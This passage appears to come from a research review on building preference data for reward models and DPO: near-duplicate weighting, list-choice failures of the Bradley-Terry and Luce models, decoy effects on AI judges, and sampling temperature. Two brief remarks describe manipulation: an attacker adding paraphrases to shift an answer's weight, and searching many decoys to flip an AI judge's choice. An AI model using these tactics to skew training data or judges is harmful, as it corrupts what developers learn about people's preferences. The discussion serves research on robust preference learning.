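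Choosing S is difficult for real text. In the Paris experiment, S was a unit cube with 1,500 dimensions. The researchers estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points in it and finding the nearest description to each, about 50 points per description. They acknowledge that much of such a cube may correspond to no reasonable answer, so they also tried a space in which every coordinate had to be within a factor of two of the same coordinate in some observed description. Romance again came first with both datasets. This is reassuring, but it covers only two spaces and one embedding model. They also ran the principal component analysis separately on each dataset, so the geometry differed between the two runs, whereas the theorem applies to a fixed geometry.

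The smoothness condition can fail too. Two answers about a medicine's dose may differ only in the position of a decimal point. An embedding might place them almost together, although any careful judge would value them very differently. The weighted fit would then treat a correct answer and a dangerous one as near-duplicates and give each less weight as an opponent.

Another assumption is that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair of answers. But preference datasets often consist of newly generated answers that each appear in only one comparison, and answers to different prompts usually aren't compared with each other. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers into "meta-alternatives" so that each group has many votes. But some groups could still be near-duplicates of each other, and someone would again have to decide where one group ends and the next begins.

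Even with perfect weights, stable scores can be inaccurate. Suppose everyone in one population scores b above a by 0.69. In another, half the annotators score b above a by 13.8, and the other half score a above b by 0.69. In both populations a gets one vote in three, so no method that uses only the votes can tell them apart. Yet the average gap between b and a is 0.69 in the first and about 6.6 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues prove that any method's error can be arbitrarily large, depending on the population. Removing the influence of duplicates doesn't help with this.

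### Sharing weight more evenly

The square example also gives oddly different weights to the nearby points (1, 1) and (0.9, 1), with one getting almost 16 times the weight of the other. As the new point approaches the corner, the corner's weight shrinks towards zero. When the two points coincide, the tie rule suddenly gives each a weight of 0.1875.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to both effects and propose a different rule. Draw a ball of radius r around each candidate. Every point inside at least one ball has one vote, which it splits equally among all the candidates within distance r. A candidate's weight is its share of the total vote. On a line, with candidates at 0, 0.2 and 10, the two rules give:

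| Candidate | Region-based weight (S runs from 0 to 10) | Ball-based weight (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that, with straight-line distance, the ball-based rule always gives near-identical candidates nearly equal weights. Small movements of the candidates change the weights only slightly. Adding a sufficiently close copy has almost no effect on the weights of candidates at least 2r away, but closer candidates can lose weight. They also show that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable, because any rule that treats symmetric candidates alike and keeps a cluster's total weight nearly fixed as copies arrive must sometimes give near-identical candidates very different weights.

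An uneven split of weight among near-duplicates has very little effect on a reward model when votes are unlimited, because the near-duplicates have almost the same win rates. It matters more with one vote per answer, because a single noisy judgment can represent a whole cluster. An attacker could also exploit the split by adding a few well-placed paraphrases that take nearly all the weight from an existing answer and replace its votes with their own.

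The ball-based rule also has practical problems. In 1,500 dimensions, two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share only about 5% of their volume, so the rule would treat the two answers as almost unrelated. A developer would need a much larger radius or far fewer dimensions. Computing the weights exactly could require adding as many as 2ⁿ pieces for n candidates, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate them from random points. For 2,000 answers, the number in a Paris dataset, their basic formula requires more than 200 billion points per answer to get every weight within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and that margin is 20 times the average weight of 0.0005. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so far fewer points may be enough in practice, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test the rule on a reward model. Its main application is benchmarks, where several similar tasks can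 give one skill too much influence.

### Near-duplicates in real preference data

Weighting individual preference pairs is feasible at a realistic scale. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method for doing this with Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public preference dataset. The method estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's errors on different parts of the RM-Bench test. It then calculates a weight for each pair so that the model should rely less on surface cues, and retrains the model with those weights. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also weights reward models' training data, and tests the approach on real human preferences.

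Neither method is designed to correct for near-duplicates. If a hundred paraphrases of one answer all help on the target test, they could all receive high weights. To correct for them, a developer would still need something like the region-based or ball-based weights.

We can't tell from the Paris experiment how many real datasets need such a correction. Procaccia and colleagues leave it to later research to find out how often clones appear in practice and which populations of annotators make them harmful. Counting paraphrases would answer only the first question. Duplicates can change the winner only if a rival does better than the leader against the repeated answer, so a researcher would need the win rates between clusters of answers as well as the clusters' sizes. When each text has a single vote, those win rates depend on how the researcher groups the answers.

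## What happens when judges choose from more than two answers?

One way to collect more votes per answer is to show each judge a longer list. Choices from longer lists can also come from ordinary work. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes software that suggests several replies to a person who is helping a user. The person sends one, and the developer trains on that choice.

The usual way to turn such choices into scores extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

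P(judge picks y) = e^(r(y)) / sum over every answer z in the list of e^(r(z))

This model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two answers. With more answers, it assumes Luce's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the ratio between two answers' chances of being chosen never depends on which other answers are on the list.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of people love dogs and half love cats, so "dog" and "cat" get 50% each when they are the only options. If all three guesses have equal scores, the formula predicts that adding "feline" cuts the share for "dog" to a third. But no dog lover would switch because of a second word for cat, so "dog" keeps its 50%, while "cat" and "feline" get about 25% each. Fitting the formula to those choices gives "dog" a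 score 0.69 higher than "cat", which wrongly predicts that "dog" would win 67% of the time against "cat" alone.

### How a majority loses to its own synonyms

In that example the copies turn a tie into a false lead. They can also make the less popular answer win. Suppose 60% of judges like answers Y1 and Y2 equally, and the other 40% like only Y3. When judges see only Y1 and Y3, Y1 wins with 60% of the votes. When they see all three, the majority splits evenly between Y1 and Y2, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The formula can reproduce these shares exactly, but only by scoring Y3 above the others by log(4/3) (about 0.29). Votes on Y1 against Y3 alone would put Y3 below Y1 by 0.41.

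Xu and colleagues simulated the full training process with the same 60-40 split. The starting language model gave answers of the majority's type 80% of the time. Training on enough pairs made it give that type consistently, but training on longer lists made it consistently give the type that only 40% of judges liked. In their setup, the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens as the dataset grows, so even a small lead in score eventually determines which type the model gives. They prove that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the judges' choices without a separate reward model, fails in the same way.

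Their proof covers lists that a language model fills at random. Let p be the share of judges in the majority, q the chance that a sampled answer is of the type they like, and k the length of the list. With three or more answers per list and unlimited data, the minority's type takes over whenever p is less than

F = (q − q^k) / (1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k)

The denominator is the chance that a list contains both types, and F is the average share of the majority's type in those mixed lists. Judges who picked at random from mixed lists would pick the majority's type a fraction F of the time. If real judges pick it less often, the fit rates that type worse than average.

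For lists of four with q at 80%, F is about 0.66, so even a 65% majority loses. For lists of ten, F is 0.78. For pairs, F is 0.5 whatever q is, so the majority wins.

Because F rises with q, the failure is more likely when the starting model already gives people what they want. With lists of four, the type of answer that 60% of people prefer wins if the samples are evenly mixed, but loses once more than about 68% of the samples are of that type.

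### The Oppenheimer experiment

The proof assumes that judges are exactly indifferent among all answers of the type they like. In 2023, Xu and colleagues tested whether the problem also occurs with real text, using a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to answer just "no", while GPT-4 usually also explained who Oppenheimer was. The researchers sampled 100 answers from each model for training and validation, and another 100 from each for testing.

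They built two training sets of 800 queries. Each query in the first set came with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, and each query in the second came with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 also simulated the judges. For 30% of queries, its instructions described someone looking for a concise answer, and for the rest, someone trying to learn more. The judges picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets.

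The researchers then trained reward models, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs agreed with the judges about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The model trained on lists of four agreed with them less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

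The reversal follows from the formula. If a GPT-3.5 answer wins 30% of pairs, Luce's condition implies that it should win only 12.5% of lists with three GPT-4 answers. Judges still chose it about 30% of the time, so the fit overestimated its appeal. GPT-4 answers made up 75% of every list, so the fit would have ranked them first only if judges had chosen them more than 75% of the time.

This experiment used one prompt, simulated judges in a lopsided mix that the researchers chose, and models that are now several generations old. But it shows that an ordinary reward model can learn the wrong order from judges whose tastes haven't changed. Later work has made it clearer that the formula causes this error, rather than the lists. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each option's value varies from person to person, and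 the values of similar options can rise and fall together. The paper proves that pairwise votes can never reveal those correlations, while choices from lists of three can.

In the pets example, "dog", "cat" and "feline" could tie in every pair whether or not the last two are synonyms. In a list of three, each would get a third of the votes if their values were unrelated. If "cat" and "feline" always appealed to the same people, "dog" would get 50% and the other two 25% each. A better model therefore needs the vote splitting that misleads the usual fit, because it shows whether answers appeal to the same people.

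The practical gain so far is small. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used people's rankings of four items to predict which of two other items they would prefer. On a dataset where everyone ranked the same types of sushi, their model, trained on lists of three, was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a Bradley-Terry model. On film ratings, the two models did almost equally well. The researchers didn't test AI answers, and their method needs every pair of items to appear together many times, which is difficult when most texts are new.

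### Pairs, favourites and full rankings

When judges pick one answer from a list, copies of an answer split the votes of the judges who prefer it. In pairwise data, each copy is an extra opponent, and a slightly worse copy can help the original by losing to it. List data and pairwise data can therefore fail on opposite populations. The right-hand column of the table shows the earlier example of teaming.

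| What judges supply | 60% like Y1 and Y2 equally, 40% like only Y3 | 60% rank A, B, B′ and 40% rank B, B′, A |
|---|---|---|
| A vote on every pair | Y1 and Y2 tie for first | B wins |
| One favourite from the list | Y3 wins | A wins |

Pairwise votes give the majority what it wants in the left-hand population, and lists do so in the right-hand one.

Xu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a developer could convert each choice from a list into several pairwise choices. Whether this helps depends on what the judge supplied. If the judge named only a favourite, the developer can record that it beat each of the other answers, but not how the others compare with one another. In the three-answer case, Y3 would then beat Y1 in 40 of every 70 records comparing the two, which again puts it ahead by log(4/3). The judges who chose Y2 also preferred Y1 to Y3, but the data don't show this.

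A full ranking compares every pair of answers, so a ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. If every judge ranks the whole list and the developer uses every pair, Y1 beats Y3 with 60% of the votes, as it should. The fit then follows average win rates, so vote splitting disappears but teaming returns. Six pairs from one judge also add less information than six independent votes would, and a margin of error that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

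The developer could instead keep each ranking whole and fit the Plackett-Luce model, which applies the list formula to the top answer, then to the best of the rest, and so on. In the three-answer case this gets the order right, because the majority's second choices also count, but it exaggerates the lead, predicting that Y1 would beat Y3 67% of the time. With more copies it can also pick the wrong winner. For example, 40% of judges might prefer four equivalent answers to a fifth, while the other 60% prefer the fifth. The fit counts a separate defeat for the fifth answer each time one of the 40% ranks a copy above it, so it ends up scoring the copies higher. Splitting the same rankings into pairs still ranks the fifth answer first.

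Another shortcut is to sample several answers, keep the best as the preferred one, and draw the rejected one separately. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model fit to such pairs ranks every pair of answers as the true reward does. The proof assumes a single true reward. If the 60-40 judges chose from lists of four, and 80% of samples were of the majority's type, that type would make up about 76% of the preferred answers but 80% of the rejected ones. The fitted model would therefore rank it below the minority's type. The threshold at which this happens is again F.

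Some training methods can make a model favour a less popular idea even when they use true pairwise votes. Inclusive learning trains a language model to give each kind of answer about as often as people prefer it, and uses the log-probability of an exact text as that text's score. Xu and colleagues consider an idea that 60% of people prefer and another that 40% prefer. If each has ten equivalent wordings, the trained model gives the popular idea 60% of the time. If the less popular idea has 100 wordings, the model gives the popular one only 13% of the time. This happens because training on the votes makes each wording of the popular idea only 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other idea, which has ten times as many wordings. Long ideas can usually be worded in more ways than short ones, so the researchers expect such methods to favour long answers.

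### Can a third answer change a judge's own preference?

People's preferences can change with the options they see, whereas the problems described so far came only from how choices were counted. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that adding a decoy, a third option clearly worse than one of the original two but not the other, can make the option that beats it more popular. If judges of AI answers react this way, no method of counting their choices from a list can fully recover what they would have preferred without the decoy.

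There is little evidence for text, and most of it concerns AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 models rank answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each judge ranked answers A and B alongside a third answer, C, and then alongside a different one, D. When the third answer came last, swapping C for D reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When it came first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. These are upper limits on any real decoy effect, because the researchers give no baseline for how often a trivial change to the prompt would also reverse the order.

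*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger comparison. Eight models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and four AI judges from different companies made 138,400 choices between two or three answers. The study compared how a model fares against an outsider when the third answer comes from the model's close relative, such as Llama 3.1 beside Llama 3.3, and when it comes from an unrelated model of similar strength. The relative should take votes mostly from the model it resembles, which would help the outsider.

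The outsider's odds against the model did rise, but only by about 10% when pooled over prompts, enough to turn an even contest into 52.5% to 47.5%. By comparison, a perfect synonym doubles the odds in the pets example. Much of the shift may have happened without judges changing their minds. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so they split the votes there while the outsider wins elsewhere. This is the Y1 and Y2 problem with kinds of prompt in place of kinds of judge. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to about 3%, and the margin of error included zero. The judges GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 still showed a clear shift of about 13%, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not.

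Bakshi and colleagues also looked at human ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen. Only one pair of related models, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and 2.1, had a clear effect, raising the unrelated model's odds by about half. For models of different sizes from the same family, the estimated effect was close to zero.

The clearest evidence that the set of options can sway a judge comes from images. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave each of five AI judges the three images that people had ranked highest for a prompt. They then added a fourth that the judge considered worse than the top two, trying up to fifty different ones. In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B picked image A from the three but switched to image B after the researchers added an image made for another prompt, which it had rated 1.1 out of 10.

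Some of these flips would happen whatever image the researchers added, so they repeated the test with fifty near-identical versions of one bad image. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, the winner depended on which image they added in 40.1% of sets with varied images and 9.0% of sets with near-identical ones. Across the five judges, the gap was 22 to 31 percentage points. Most of the gap remained after the researchers averaged over different orders of the images. Qwen3-VL-8B also showed an effect with text decoys on VL-RewardBench, a test set for judges that handle both images and text.

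These figures describe what a search through fifty images can find. A single decoy changed the winner about as often as a single near-identical image or a plain grey square. A decoy that turns up by chance is therefore no worse than any other small change, but someone who can try many decoys has a good chance of finding one that changes the winner. The order of the list also matters. When Chang and colleagues shuffled eight images without adding any, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its pick in 62.5% of groups.

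Showing the judge two images at a time, in both orders, removed nearly all of the decoy effect. It also led to better picks from groups of eight, achieving 64% of the possible improvement on a separate quality score, compared with 48% when the judge saw all eight images in one list and 43% when it rated each image alone. Comparing pairs took 56 queries per group, while a list takes one.

Seeing two answers side by side still affects how a judge rates each one. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing their content, AI judges reversed about 35% of their pairwise preferences but only about 9% of those based on separate scores. Scoring each answer separately keeps the other answers from affecting its score, but Chang and colleagues found such scores too coarse to distinguish answers of similar quality.

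## How do sampling temperature and the choice of generating models affect preference data?

Judges can only compare the answers that a developer gives them. To build a preference dataset, a developer usually goes through six steps:

1. Collect prompts.
2. Choose one or more language models to write answers.
3. Set the sampling temperature and any other limits on the models' word choices.
4. Decide how many answers to generate for each prompt.
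5. Have people, an AI judge or a reward model score the answers.
6. Mark one answer as preferred and another as rejected, and leave out the rest.

The generating models, the sampling temperature and the number of samples determine which answers appear and how often. The last step determines which comparisons are used for training.

### How published recipes build their pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, gathered 63,967 instructions and drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Each model also received a randomly drawn principle in its system prompt, which made the answers more varied. GPT-4 then read all four answers together and scored them from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 340,025 pairs. GPT-4 was also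 in the pool, so it sometimes judged its own answers.

The pool deliberately includes models of several sizes from the same family. Related models tend to write in a similar style, so each style appears in both good and bad answers. This makes it harder for a reward model to predict the winner from style alone.

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) generated every answer with the model they were about to train, so that the data would resemble what the model already writes. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers scored the answers with a model called PairRM and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Ranking the answers with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, significantly improved the trained models.

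*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, combines the two approaches. Like UltraFeedback, it uses four randomly chosen models per prompt, but it draws them from a newer pool. For some prompts, one answer comes from the model being trained and the other from a different model. GPT-4o scores the answers, and the highest-scoring one is paired with a lower-scoring one. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), the dataset has 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o's scores cost about $10,000.

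Geng and colleagues propose a much cheaper method that uses no judge. A larger model writes every preferred answer, and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. The institute's next generation of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), used this idea. For the reasoning model, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The developers had too few open reasoning models to fill a pool. They filtered the preferred answers for irrelevant topics and mentions of other AI developers, but did not filter the rejected answers because a wrong answer might provide a useful contrast.

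*Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) built preference pairs from simulated Chatbot Arena battles between the model in training and selected opponents, with Llama-3-70B as judge. The 7-billion-parameter model was compared with Command R+, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5, and the larger model with two versions of GPT-4 and an earlier WizardLM model. After each round of training, the updated model generated new answers for the next round of battles, so the answers being compared changed as the model improved.

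### A temperature change that switches the winner

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

A higher temperature can change which answer wins. The votes of the 100 judges from earlier put A first until C makes up more than 40% of the comparison set. Suppose a model has one phrasing of A, with probability 0.4, one of B, with probability 0.3, and ten of C, each with probability 0.03. For simplicity, the temperature applies to whole answers. At a temperature of 1.5, the weight is 0.543 for A, 0.448 for B and 0.097 for each phrasing of C. The ten phrasings of C have a total weight of 0.965, so C's share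 rises from 30% to 49% and A no longer comes first.

| Temperature | A's share of samples | B's share | C's share | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.8% | 34.7% | 3.5% | 53.6% | 44.5% | A |
| 1.0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 54.5% | 52.0% | A |
| 1.5 | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49.3% | 54.8% | 57.1% | B |

The winner changes at a temperature of about 1.22. C gains because each of its phrasings is unlikely on its own, and raising the temperature makes unlikely phrasings more common. The near-duplicate weights described earlier are meant to cancel this kind of effect.

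In practice, temperature acts on each token, so its effect also depends on where the phrasings diverge. Suppose the first token determines whether the model writes A, B or C, and the second picks one of C's ten phrasings. Raising the temperature to 1.5 then increases C's share only from 30% to 31%, and A still wins. C reaches 49% only if its ten phrasings already differ at the first token.

A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows how such a change would affect a model trained with DPO, which skips the separate reward model. If preferred and rejected answers are independent draws, the best-fitting model satisfies

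new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × (y's share of preferred answers / y's share of rejected answers)^k

where k is larger when the penalty for leaving the starting model is weaker. If developers collect votes on randomly drawn pairs, the ratio in brackets equals y's average win rate divided by one minus that rate. At a temperature of 1, the ratio is 1.20 for A and 1.08 for B. At 1.5, it is 1.21 for A and 1.33 for B. Pan and colleagues' training settings correspond to a k of 10. With that value, training would multiply A's probability by 2.7 times as much as B's in the first case, and B's by 2.6 times as much as A's in the second. These figures are approximate because the two answers in a voted pair are not quite independent.

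### What the selection rule removes

Many recipes don't pair answers at random. Suppose a developer samples five answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, and a reward model ranks A above B and B above C. SimPO pairs the highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked one. Under this rule, 76% of prompts give a pair with A over C, 16% give A over B and 7% give B over C. The remaining 1.5% give no usable pair because all five answers are the same. B makes up 30% of the samples but appears in only 23% of the pairs. With 20 samples per prompt, more than 99.9% of the pairs are A over C.

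Temperature can't put B ahead of A under this rule, because the reward model prefers A whenever it compares the two. But temperature still affects which answers are available. The chance that five samples contain no C is 84% at a temperature of 0.5, 17% at 1 and 3% at 1.5. The reward model's ranking may also depend on the comparison set used to train it.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how this rule performs as the number of samples grows. They kept the temperature at 0.8 and sampled between 5 and 200 answers per prompt from four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then trained each model with DPO on its own highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. As the number of samples grew, the models'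 scores fluctuated or fell, even though a larger sample offers better answers to learn from. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores clearly declined.

To find out why, the researchers measured the mean and standard deviation of the reward scores for each prompt's 200 answers. They picked seven answers per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They then trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 trained models.

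The best rejected answer was generally one scoring two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the lowest-scoring one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% when trained on pairs of answers two standard deviations above and below the mean, about three percentage points higher than when trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Its win rate was only 34.6% when both answers were good, at two and one standard deviations above the mean. Pairing the highest with the lowest gave the lowest training loss, which may mean that the model overfitted to differences that were too easy to spot.

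Xiao and colleagues then tried a simpler rule: the preferred answer is the highest-scoring of all the samples, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of five random samples. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 49.1% under this rule and 42.0% when the rejected answer was the lowest-scoring of all 400. The model, temperature, reward model and way of choosing the preferred answer were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the choice of rejected answer matters.

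The researchers describe the lowest of five scores as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean. But if the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 400 averages about 3 below. The result therefore supports avoiding the very worst answers more than it supports an exact cutoff.

### Is a better preferred answer worth more than a wider gap?

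When a developer improves the preferred answer and keeps the same rejected one, the quality gap between them also grows. Pan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the better preferred answer from the effect of the wider gap. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, before its preference training, and used a reward model to rank five answers per prompt.

When the worst answer to each UltraFeedback prompt was always rejected, changing the preferred answer from the second-worst to the best raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always preferred, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer was rejected. In datasets built to keep the gap between preferred and rejected answers roughly constant, better preferred answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points. A wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers were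 identical.

Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 model and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained it to prefer answers from Qwen2.5-3B over answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the full Tülu 3 dataset. GPT-4o rated the preferred answers 3.98 out of 5 in the Qwen dataset and 4.44 in the Tülu 3 dataset.

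Geng and colleagues also built a dataset from every pair of the seven Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Benchmark performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Preferred answers had to be roughly as good as the trained model's own, but making them better than that added little.

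A larger model's answers did not always help. Pairing answers from the 72B model with answers from the 32B or 14B model left the trained model worse than it was before training. Training made both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does more harm when both answers are much better than the trained model can write, because training then discourages good behaviour.

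Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Pan and colleagues found large effects on AlpacaEval 2, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% across all their UltraFeedback tiers. This can't explain everything, because Geng and colleagues' cheap pairs also beat the Tülu 3 dataset on AlpacaEval 2, by 36.1% to 32.8%. Pan and colleagues' weaker preferred answers, many of them from 2023 models, may also have been below the level that Geng and colleagues found necessary. Geng and colleagues' datasets differ in which models wrote the answers as well as in the quality gap, so a difference in style could account for some of their results.

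### Answers that never appear

Pan and colleagues prove that a step of DPO training does not change the probability of an answer that never appears in the comparisons. A developer who samples at a low temperature might therefore miss a rare but excellent answer, and training would then not directly make the model more likely to produce it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that good answers also give a stronger training signal when they appear more often.

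However, the proof assumes that each answer can be adjusted separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred answer had three sections with bold headings and the rejected answer had two. The model wrote an average of 5.9 such sections before training and 81.1 afterwards, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the researchers swapped the labels, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three sections, it was 6.1. Training on comparisons can therefore push a model far outside the range of the answers compared, since this model learned to add headings from examples that had fewer than it already used.

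### When one model writes all the preferred answers

A recipe with two fixed generators makes this kind of learning risky, because any habit that differs between them can predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well someone could guess the preferred answer from one feature alone, such as whether it contains bullet points:

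accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |share of preferred answers with the feature − share of rejected answers with it|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of answers and the smaller one in 30%, looking for bullet points identifies the preferred answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. Balancing the habits across the whole dataset isn't enough either. If the larger model uses bullet points 40 points more often in coding answers and 40 points less often in maths answers, the overall accuracy could be 50%, but it would be 70% within each topic. A model can tell the topics apart and learn a different shortcut for each.

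When the answers come from a varied pool of models, a model that often uses bullet points writes the better answer in some comparisons and the worse one in others, so bullet points tend not to become a shortcut for predicting which answer is better. The shortcut remains if a feature does correlate with quality, for example if stronger models usually write longer answers.

To test this, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset for the small model OLMo 2 1B. The original answers came from many models, and an AI judge had ranked them. They then made a second version in which Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. They trained six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Aya and Mistral families on each version. All six improved on average with the original data. With the second version, three got worse, and the other three stayed about the same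 or improved much less.

Other pairs of generators gave similar results. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points over four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost 0.1 points on average when trained on data from fixed pairs. This comparison changes both the number of generators and the labelling method, since only the original data used a judge. Curci and colleagues therefore tested adding more generators while labelling the answers by model size. This recovered part of the difference for most of the models they tested, which suggests that a variety of generators helps even without a judge.

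Geng and colleagues had found no such penalty when they trained the larger OLMo 2 7B. Its average score was 55.0 when trained on responses from a fixed pair of Qwen2.5 models, compared with 54.8 when trained on the original OLMo 2 preference data. The two studies used different generators, benchmarks and sizes of trained model, so it isn't clear which of these explains the conflict. The Olmo 3 developers trained their non-reasoning model on both fixed pairs and judged pairs from a pool, and report that each added something the other lacked.

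Including answers from the model being trained can help too. Pan and colleagues generated eight answers per prompt from their model at a temperature of 0.6, paired the best one with the original preferred answer, and used the reward model to choose between them. Doing this for 10% of prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the original preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were worse. Raising the proportion to 20% gave no further gain.

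### What happens when developers change the temperature?

None of these comparisons varied the temperature at which models wrote the training data, and there is much less evidence on its effect. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) sampled training answers at a temperature of 1 with no limit on rare tokens. In early experiments, lowering both the temperature and top-p (which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p) made the rewards less varied and the trained models worse. Because both settings changed at once, the experiments don't show how much of the harm came from temperature.

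*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) splits writing into two stages, in which a model first samples the intent of an answer and then writes the answer. This lets the ideas vary more than the wording. In an ablation on DPO training, a higher temperature for the intent than for the wording gave higher rewards than equal temperatures did at the same diversity. At high diversity, the gain sometimes exceeded 25%. On another benchmark, the split made no difference. The experiment isolates how temperature is divided between the two stages, but it doesn't test ordinary single-stage sampling. It also measures rewards and diversity rather than votes, so it doesn't show whether a different answer would win a vote.

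We therefore have no direct experimental test of the A, B and C calculation. To run one, researchers would need to sample answers to the same prompts from one model at several temperatures, have the same judges vote on random pairs, and check whether the order of the main ideas changes.

### Temperature at evaluation time

Temperature also matters when comparing finished models, because each model needs a temperature setting to write the answers that judges see. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) compared training methods at several temperatures on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise. As the temperature fell, models trained with DPO did better, while those trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, did worse, probably because the PPO models had been trained at a temperature of 1. The paper's own method won at every temperature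 tested.

*GOPO* (2026) reports closer contests. It compares GOPO, a training method that uses ranked rewards, with the established method GRPO at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. For each of two sizes of Qwen3 model, an AI judge compared the two methods' models at seven points between 10% and 70% of the way through training. On TL;DR, GOPO won or tied all 14 comparisons at every temperature. On the chat dataset UltraChat, the winner depended on the temperature in 8 of the 14. At one point, for example, GOPO won 57% of the time at 0.1 and 47% at 0.9. But most of the reversals were small and followed no consistent direction, so chance may have caused many of them.

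The best temperature for one model can also be higher than people expect. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) varied only the temperature while a small model continued Shakespeare's sonnets, with 20 random seeds per setting. The average score, which measures overlap with the real text, was lowest at 0.5 and peaked around 1.5. Results became less stable at 2.0. The study used a top-p of 0.9, which removed the least likely tokens and probably made the high temperatures safer.

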